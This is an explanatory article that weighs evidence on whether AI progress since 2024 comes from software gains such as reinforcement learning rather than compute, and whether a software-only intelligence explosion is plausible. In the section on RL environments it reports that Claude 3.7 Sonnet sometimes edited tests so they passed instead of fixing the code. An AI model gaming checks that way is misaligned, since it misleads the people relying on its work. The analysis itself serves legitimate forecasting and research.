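# The shift from compute scaling to software gains and the plausibility of a software-only intelligence explosion

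## What a software-only intelligence explosion is and what changed in how AI improves

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that progress keeps accelerating with no additional chips. A common objection to the broader idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, is that better chips need new designs and new factories, which take years. The software-only version avoids this objection because companies can change the software on machines they already own. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the case. It uses "software" to mean nearly everything apart from the hardware: the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, small efficiency tweaks, prompts and the programs that surround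 a finished model.

Until about 2024, the leading companies improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text with more chips. Since then, much of the improvement has come from having models practise tasks and adjusting them based on the results, from data that models help generate, and from programs that let a model use tools and work for longer. These look like software gains. If they are, and if AI can take over the work of producing them, a software-only explosion becomes more plausible. Researchers dispute both conditions.

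### What the term leaves out

AI that merely helps researchers does not amount to an intelligence explosion. Forethought reported in 2025 that several AI researchers credited GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code, with roughly doubling their productivity while programming. Such tools speed up the research that improves them, which creates some feedback, but the overall pace comes to depend on the tasks that only people can do. Some writers call any such loop "recursive self-improvement". Others keep the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that runs without people. Because of this ambiguity, two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and their co-authors avoid it as a technical term in a paper on the economics of the subject. They ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining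 acceleration", in which the growth rate of progress rises even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay fixed.

Full automation of AI research is not enough for an explosion either, though Forethought expects it to speed up progress a lot. The chips used to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of 2025. If those copies could do research as well as good human researchers, Forethought guesses that the time software efficiency takes to double might fall from about six months to a month or two. But improvements tend to get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Forethought illustrates this with two cases in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and the number of AI researchers doubles each time efficiency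 does. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. Forethought calls this a fizzle, though progress can still be very fast for a year or so. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, which is an explosion.

AI progress can also accelerate because companies buy more chips or engineers design better ones. That growth depends on factories, electricity and investors, and it would continue alongside any software feedback. Forethought accepts that the stock of chips will change but holds it fixed to see what software could do alone. The distinction matters in practice because many proposals for governing AI track chips or set thresholds of computing power, and rapid software progress would make those measures outdated.

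### How companies build and measure models

A large language model is a neural network that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It does this using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of setting those numbers, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The usual measure for this stage is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in text it has not trained on. Researchers mostly quote its logarithm, also known as the loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally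 likely tokens.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Some of it teaches a model to follow instructions or to answer in ways that people prefer. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it based on each attempt's score. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a common procedure in which the model answers the same question several times, sometimes hundreds, a grader scores every answer, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the result. For other tasks, a second model can grade the answers against a written rubric.

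An RL environment is a task that a model can practise on, together with its starting state, tools and grader. In a coding environment, the starting state might be software with a known bug, and the tools might be an editor and a terminal. The grader might be a set of tests that fail until the model fixes the bug. Getting the grader right is hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes edited the tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code.

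A scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the program around a model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and retries. On its own, a language model only produces text. With a scaffold, it can search the web, run code, read the error message and try again. A developer can improve the scaffold without training anything.

Training and running AI models both use compute, or chip time, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training compute goes into final training runs, experiment compute into research trials, and inference compute into running finished models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI also found that final runs took a minority of research compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax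 and Z.ai, based on spending the companies disclosed before listing their shares.

Two measures of capability come up constantly. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's 2025 figure for OpenAI's model o3 was about an hour and a half at a 50% success rate, meaning that o3 completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Both measures rise when a company uses more compute and when it improves its software, so neither can show by itself which of the two caused an improvement.

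### From larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning

Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI improved its models chiefly by scaling up pretraining, which Ord estimates grew by a factor of about a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4. During that period it was also developing another approach, training models to reason. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 the company got the first results that made it confident it could scale up this training. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of steps that lead to correct answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and o3 followed in 2025.

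OpenAI also tried scaling up pretraining compute once more, using about ten times as much for GPT-4.5, which came out on February 27, 2025, as for GPT-4. The model was a disappointment. The blogger tmychow recalls in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that OpenAI drew attention in its own launch video to how GPT-4.5 trailed o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much, and that OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's retirement within two months.

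OpenAI had historically used about a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT, but GPT-5, which followed in August, probably took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until the autumn of 2024, most language models had received about a hundred times as much pretraining as post-training. Post-training was therefore cheap to enlarge, and new reasoning techniques made enlarging it worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its round figures, the cost of a model falls from $202 million ($200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training) to $22 million ($20 million and $2 million). Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied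 the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments and more practice data than OpenAI had time for while Anthropic's models were ahead in coding.

The GPT-5 finding covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI estimates from press projections that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

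Writing for the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) make a stronger claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. This claim does not come from OpenAI, and even if true, it would not describe the whole industry. Kourabi and Patel add that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining over the same period. Demand for training data did shift toward RL, though. A product head at Scale AI, which supplies such data to several developers, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

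### Whether pretraining stalled

People who say that pretraining has stalled can mean that larger runs no longer lower the loss, that companies stopped making the runs much larger, or that each tenfold increase in size now yields less of what users want. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

To test whether larger pretraining runs still improve models, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 family as a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, so its methods had little time to change. tmychow used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, then extended the trend to GPT-4.5, which scored on or slightly above it. The test is rough because it applies a trend from one company's models to another's, and because benchmark scores also reflect post-training,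 which had improved by 2025. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4.5 was less a failure of scaling than a model released after cheaper methods had already raised expectations.

Total compute kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would have grown more than fiftyfold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but Epoch AI also observes in its GPT-5 analysis that most of the best models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Both can be true because the models with the most training compute were often not the best ones. Leading companies also kept acquiring chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the world total, according to Epoch AI. Much of the shift is therefore in what companies use compute for.

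Some analysts concluded in 2025 that the scaling of pretraining had only paused. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to keep up the old pattern, twice as much as the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Post-training offered cheaper gains, but once it takes up a large part of the budget, tripling it costs nearly as much as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected post-training's rapid growth to last not much more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. tmychow made the same forecast because long chains of reasoning are expensive to run and a larger model needs fewer steps to reach an answer.

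Events in 2026 mostly fit the idea of a pause in pretraining scale-ups. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) calls GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April under the internal codename Spud, the company's first new scale-up of pretraining since GPT-4.5. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gives the same account. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Spud "a new pre-train", and it puts Anthropic's Mythos in the same class of larger models. Reinforcement learning (RL) did not shrink to make room for pretraining. Kan and colleagues say that OpenAI used the cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips on which it "trained" GPT-5.5 only for RL.

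OpenAI has since published its own pretraining record. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models (in plain perplexity, from 2.7 to 2.5 to under 2.3). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the points in between as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 on. This agrees with the account of a pause but puts its end at GPT-5.3 rather than GPT-5.5. Kan and colleagues mention, and dismiss, another model codenamed Garlic, which may explain the difference. The record is limited because the held-out text is small and the models do not all divide text into tokens the same way, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI also concedes, according to Mint's *Explained*, that perplexity misses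 whatever chain-of-thought reasoning adds. The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is therefore consistent with models that were improving through post-training.

OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pretraining and RL both depend on compute and software. A better pretraining recipe is software progress, and RL uses a large and fast-growing amount of compute. OpenAI also treats RL as a way of drawing out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. If that is right, the gains of 2024 and 2025 were partly a delayed result of earlier and larger pretraining runs.

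### Two readings of the shift

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). People who disagree about what this shift means for an intelligence explosion tend to differ on whether they emphasize the return to research or the big computers.

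On an optimistic view, AI research is now the kind of work that AI is good at. Researchers write tasks and graders, generate and filter data, adjust training recipes, and program scaffolds. All of this work is digital, and a developer can try many of the ideas on a small model before paying for a large run. AI already does some of it. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that turns past changes in public code into practice tasks. A language model writes the installation instructions for each task, and the software's own tests confirm that the task works. Patel and AJ argue that progress in RL makes further RL easier because better models are also better graders. Pachocki suggests that something similar could happen in pretraining, where simple ideas have gone unnoticed for years, and that fundamental advances could come in an avalanche as soon as 2027. If skilled labour is what limits this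 work, AI would add to the supply of it.

On the sceptical reading, software progress still depends on large amounts of compute. On Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, OpenAI stopped where it did because going further would have required data it did not have, or experiments for which it lacked the compute or time. Hiring more programmers would not by itself provide more compute. The gains may also be narrow. Ord calculates that a model in pretraining receives about 3 bits of information from each token, whereas RL on a pass-or-fail task gives it at most one bit for an entire attempt, which on long tasks may run to a million tokens. He suspects that RL therefore greatly improves the skills that companies choose to train but does little for others, though he allows that graded scores could carry more information and that some bits are worth far more than others. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher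 bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to build training datasets, similarly argues that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into a task that a grader can score. If this is true of research judgement, models could keep improving at code and mathematics without becoming much better at deciding which experiment to run.

The METR researchers take such bottlenecks seriously. They examine those in data, experiments, training compute and inference compute, find overwhelming evidence for none of them, and cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Going further requires estimating how much of recent progress came from software and how much from compute, and deciding whether the gains from RL are software gains or the product of the compute that RL uses. It also depends on whether AI labour can produce the environments and data that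 further training needs, and whether a better scaffold leads to more improvements or is made redundant by the next model. Another unknown is which parts of AI research AI can carry out without people, and how far a shortage of experiments would hold back the rest. Even rough answers would make it possible to calculate whether the feedback would sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, and to forecast how fast it would run and how far it would go. A further question is which published signals, from companies or outside evaluators, would show that it had started.

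## How to separate software progress from compute growth

Nobody can observe software progress directly, so researchers infer it from the part of AI progress that compute does not explain. They fix a level of capability, such as a score on a test, find the models that reached it in successive years, and record how much training compute each one took. If later models got there with less, the researchers credit the saving to software. In its simplest form the calculation is

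capability = efficiency × training compute

or C = A × T, which makes efficiency equal to C/T. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the METR-led paper on self-sustaining acceleration, compare this with the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that remains after they have counted the extra workers and machines.

Suppose a model needs 9 × 10^23 FLOP to reach some score this year, 3 × 10^23 next year and 1 × 10^23 the year after. The compute needed falls to a third each year, so efficiency triples. Researchers often give such rates as natural logarithms, because they can then add gains instead of multiplying them. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so efficiency grows by 1.10 log points a year and doubles every 7.6 months. If training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 log points, then effective compute (A × T)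 grows 13.5-fold, or 2.60 log points. Software accounts for 1.10 of the 2.60 log points, or 42%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year.

The weakness of this approach is that A is a remainder, so anything that raises capability without appearing in T counts as efficiency, even if no one improved a method. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one.

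### Why the estimates disagree

Published rates run from about 9% a year to sixtyfold, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people measured.

The usual starting point is a historical rate for pretraining. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year (1.8 to 5.3), which Cunningham and colleagues round to three. Growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did. The data end before reasoning models appeared, so the rate may not describe current progress.

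A newer estimate uses benchmark scores in place of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and described a model's place on it as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. This is the earlier equation in logarithms, with b standing for k log A. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute and in nothing else, so they compared different sizes within Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each of which used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

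That result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a software rate of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. When k is lower, extra compute adds less capability, so more of the observed progress is attributed to software. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, and they are based on three model families with four models each. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

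Other estimates of software progress cover post-training as well as pretraining, so they include methods that a test of text prediction misses. Cunningham and colleagues list two such estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the rate at about 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts it at tenfold.

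The highest rates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. These rates measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once a stronger model already has it. Developers catching up can copy known methods and train on the leader's outputs. The price of reaching a fixed score has also fallen quickly, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year according to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). For models with published weights on one science benchmark, better algorithms account for only about a 3.2-fold fall a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That figure concerns inference compute, which Tadepalli considers the more relevant kind because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips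 can run.

At the low end of the estimates, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used experiments to reconstruct the pretraining gains from 2012 to 2023. It found gains of 2.1-fold a year for the largest runs. Gains available to developers at any scale totaled 2.6-fold over the whole period, or about 9% a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Log points per year |
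|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, part independent of scale | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | 0.09 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, total | Pretraining at the largest scales, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | about 1.1 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Pretraining and post-training | about 3.5× | 1.27 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark capability of leading models | about 6× (1–50×) | 1.77 |
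| Anson Ho's essay | Pretraining and post-training | 10× | 2.30 |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress | 16–60× | 2.8–4.1 |

The catch-up rates are the least useful for judging whether a software-only explosion is plausible, because an AI system advancing the frontier has no stronger model to copy. The disagreement between the twofold and tenfold estimates matters more, because in Tadepalli's simulations the rate of efficiency progress is the largest single source of uncertainty about whether the feedback sustains itself.

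### The software share of time-horizon growth

The same arithmetic can divide the growth of METR's time horizon between software and compute. Tadepalli compares the rate of algorithmic progress from Whitfill and colleagues, 1.27 log points a year, with growth in training compute of 1.50 log points a year. Software's share is 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 46%. The confidence interval around the 1.27 is wide (0.67 to 3.61), so the share could range from 31% to 71%. Two other sources for the software rate give similar shares of 52% (the capability scale of the *Rosetta Stone* paper) and 40% (the 2024 pretraining study).

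METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to the data Tadepalli uses. If companies stopped adding chips and software kept improving just as fast, the time horizon would grow at 46% of that rate, doubling every 285 days. But the researchers who supplied the 1.27 assume that software would have improved more slowly without the growth in compute.

Whitfill and colleagues build a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the horizon must grow in proportion to compute. If compute stopped growing, so would the horizon. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, some milestones arrive much later than the trend alone suggests, including a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, which arrives seven years later. But the model's assumptions rule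 out a software-only explosion, as they point out, so its forecasts are not evidence against one. Evidence against one would have to show that software gains depend on compute.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They ran ablations on a small, modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. In an ablation, researchers swap one component for its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

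Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured gain from combining the changes was 7.9-fold. Improvements overlap, so multiplying published gains overstates the total. Even with allowances for untested changes (better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and networks that activate only some of their parts for each token), the total came to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times too small.

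Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. For each design, they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove and fitted a curve to the rest. The remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and, more slowly, as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs. To match the transformer's loss, an LSTM's compute therefore has to grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. With every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows by a factor of about 2.4. A transformer without the main refinements made since 2017 scaled almost as well as the modern one (−0.089), so those refinements save roughly the same fraction of compute at any size, unlike the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which saves a larger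 fraction as compute grows.

When extended to the training budgets of 2023, the curves account for most of the historical gain. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and data, which developers learned to do from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, contributes another 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For someone training on only 10^16 FLOP, the decade's gain may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law.

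Measured efficiency can therefore grow without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same sparse design. The series' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. So a rate of software progress means little unless we know the baseline.

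The extrapolation is very long, though, so small errors in the exponents grow into large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain across that range. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at scale than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments did not vary the training data, which some researchers think accounts for most software progress, and they exclude everything after 2023, including reinforcement learning. The finding that the largest pretraining gains of that decade grew with scale looks fairly solid, but the exact multipliers do not, and nobody has yet shown that post-training gains also grow with scale.

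### What happens to such gains when compute is fixed

Cunningham and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that C = A × T is the wrong formula for progress to date. "Conclusive" seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models, but their appendix gives a clear picture of what is at stake. They offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better software raises capability only while A is smaller than T. If compute is fixed at T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect because min(A, T) is still 10, whereas under C = A × T capability would have reached 10,000. If T then doubles to 20, the improved software starts to help, and capability rises to 400.

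In a world like this, automating AI research on a fixed stock of chips would give a burst of progress that stalls at T². The AI researchers might keep producing better algorithms, but nobody would have enough compute to benefit from them. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that helps only at scale can look unremarkable in small trials, so a shortage of compute would make such methods harder to find as well as to use.

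Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found large-scale methods because compute was growing and work at large scale was rewarded. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that need far more compute than anyone owns, and no way to test them. By the same logic, people or AI systems facing a long freeze on compute would look for ways to get more out of runs of the size available to them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If that search succeeded, the historical dependence on scale would reflect what researchers had been aiming at rather than a limit on what software can do.

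A little evidence supports the reply. GPT-2's loss is a modest target by current standards, and a 700-fold saving in seven years is much more than the small-scale ablations suggest. However, Cunningham and colleagues don't break that figure down, and better data may explain a good part of it. The ablations covered methods that became standard in large models, so they would have missed tricks that help only small ones. The evidence against the reply is that academic researchers have worked with little compute for the whole period, and no known small-scale discovery of theirs rivals the transformer.

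Compute would be fixed at today's level, which is far above that of the runs in these experiments. Every method that works at today's scale would remain available, including those nobody has found yet. Nobody knows how far A is below T. A software-only explosion could therefore happen and still end early, and the historical data cannot show how early.

### Errors that look like software progress

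Missing compute is the most serious problem for estimates since 2024. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 10^25 for reinforcement learning, but outsiders record only the pretraining. Efficiency then appears to have doubled even though no method has improved. Companies publish little about their post-training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues say the data they would most like for estimating this rate is the training compute of models since 2024. Estimates often omit the compute used to generate synthetic data. The extra inference compute that reasoning models use on each question is often missing as well, because T counts only training.

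This error should produce a jump in efficiency that starts with reasoning models and is largely confined to them. Roughly such a jump did occur. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, the capability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The fitted break comes some months before o1, so the timing matches only loosely. Reasoning methods did bring real gains, but how much of the jump is due to software depends on how large the reinforcement-learning runs were. Recomputing efficiency with all the compute included would show whether the jump remains.

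Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a similar error. The weaker model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so the weaker model looks more efficient than it is. The usual sign is that small, cheap models improve much faster than the best ones. Distilled small models also score too well for their size compared with larger models in the same family, which makes compute look less useful than it is, lowers k, and raises the estimated rate of software progress. The Llama 3.1 result has this pattern, although Ho and colleagues believe that the smaller Llama 3.1 models were not distilled.

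Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify. Adding them back lowered the central estimate from about sixfold to about fivefold a year, so distillation seems to cause little error in their data. But companies rarely disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues suggest that even o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

A developer can also train a model toward a particular benchmark, which raises its score above what its other results predict. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better than Ho and colleagues' scale predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the companies specialise. Specialising is different from cheating, because a model that has become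 better at programming in general has made real, if narrow, progress.

Testing models on new problems of the same kind can separate general skill from familiarity with the old test, because only general skill carries over. Comparing benchmarks with one another works less well when every company trains for the same sorts of test, because scores then rise together, no model stands out, and the whole gain is counted as software progress. The 38 benchmarks in the index probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, where developers have concentrated much of their reinforcement learning.

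## How to tell whether reinforcement-learning gains are compute gains

Estimates of software progress since 2024 often leave out RL compute, so they can't show whether reasoning models improved through better methods or more compute. The difference matters for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. AI researchers could still find better methods, but a developer could increase RL compute only by running the chips for longer or taking them from other work.

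A model's RL gains can come from more compute or from a better training recipe, meaning the developer's choices about how to train, such as the algorithm or the numerical precision. Separating the two requires knowing how much RL compute rose and estimating how much the old recipe would have gained from that rise alone. The remaining improvement should match the new recipe's advantage over the old one when both get the same compute.

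### How much RL compute rose

OpenAI has said that o3 took ten times as much training compute as o1. In a 2025 forecast, Epoch AI takes this figure to cover RL alone. The same OpenAI chart supports that reading, because it shows an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scoring about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little total compute would be very unlikely to score that well. Epoch AI counts four months between the releases of o1 and o3.

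In his late-2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates how much scaling up RL adds to total training compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only about 9%. The next tenfold increase brings RL level with pretraining and nearly doubles the total. The one after that multiplies the total by 5.5.

Epoch AI based its forecast on the same logic. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow.

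The best-documented early case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had benchmark scores similar to o1's. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) for the RL used to train R1-Zero, an experimental model related to R1. That is 3.75% of R1-Zero's pretraining compute. For R1 itself, Epoch AI used an outside estimate of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining. These figures cover different models in different units, so they don't contradict each other, but they leave a wide range for RL's share of compute, even at an unusually open company. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would match pretraining compute in under six months starting from 3.75%, and in under three starting from 20%.

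Epoch AI puts the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute much lower for some models, at under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both models first learned from solutions written by other companies' reasoning models, and the ratios leave out the RL compute used to train those reasoning models.

By July 2025, the fast phase was ending for at least one company. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that the model's RL had used about as much compute as its pretraining. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point. This fits the first half of Epoch AI's forecast. To test the second half, that growth would settle at about fourfold a year, we would need to know how much compute one company used for RL on successive models.

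Even a disclosed ratio of RL to pretraining compute can be hard to interpret when one company builds on another's model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, built from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Cursor continued the pretraining on mostly code and then applied large-scale RL. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 also starts from Moonshot's model. For either Composer model, the RL compute would look small compared with all of the pretraining, but much larger compared with only the pretraining Cursor did itself.

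A chess experiment gives some idea of how compute might end up divided between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and fitted a formula for the best way to divide a compute budget between the two. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If the best share changes this slowly at larger scales too, RL compute will grow only a little faster than total compute, much as Epoch AI expected. The percentages may not hold for frontier models, since the largest budget the formula covered was about 100,000 times smaller than a frontier training run.

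### What the scaling curve predicts

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how RL responds to compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program can check. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

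- R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B is the steepness of the curve. A higher B means that the model gets from the low end to the ceiling with a smaller multiple of compute.

With a starting pass rate of 0.2, a ceiling of 0.6 and an exponent B of 1, the pass rate at the midpoint compute is 0.2 + 0.4/2, or 0.40. At ten times that compute it is 0.2 + 0.4/1.1, or 0.564, and at a hundred times it is 0.596. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points and the second adds 3. If B were 2, the pass rate would already be 0.596 at ten times the midpoint compute.

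Suppose a company starts at the midpoint, multiplies its RL compute by ten, changes the recipe, and reports a pass rate of 0.63. The total gain is 23 percentage points. On the old recipe's curve, the extra compute accounts for 16.4 of them, which leaves 6.6 for the new recipe.

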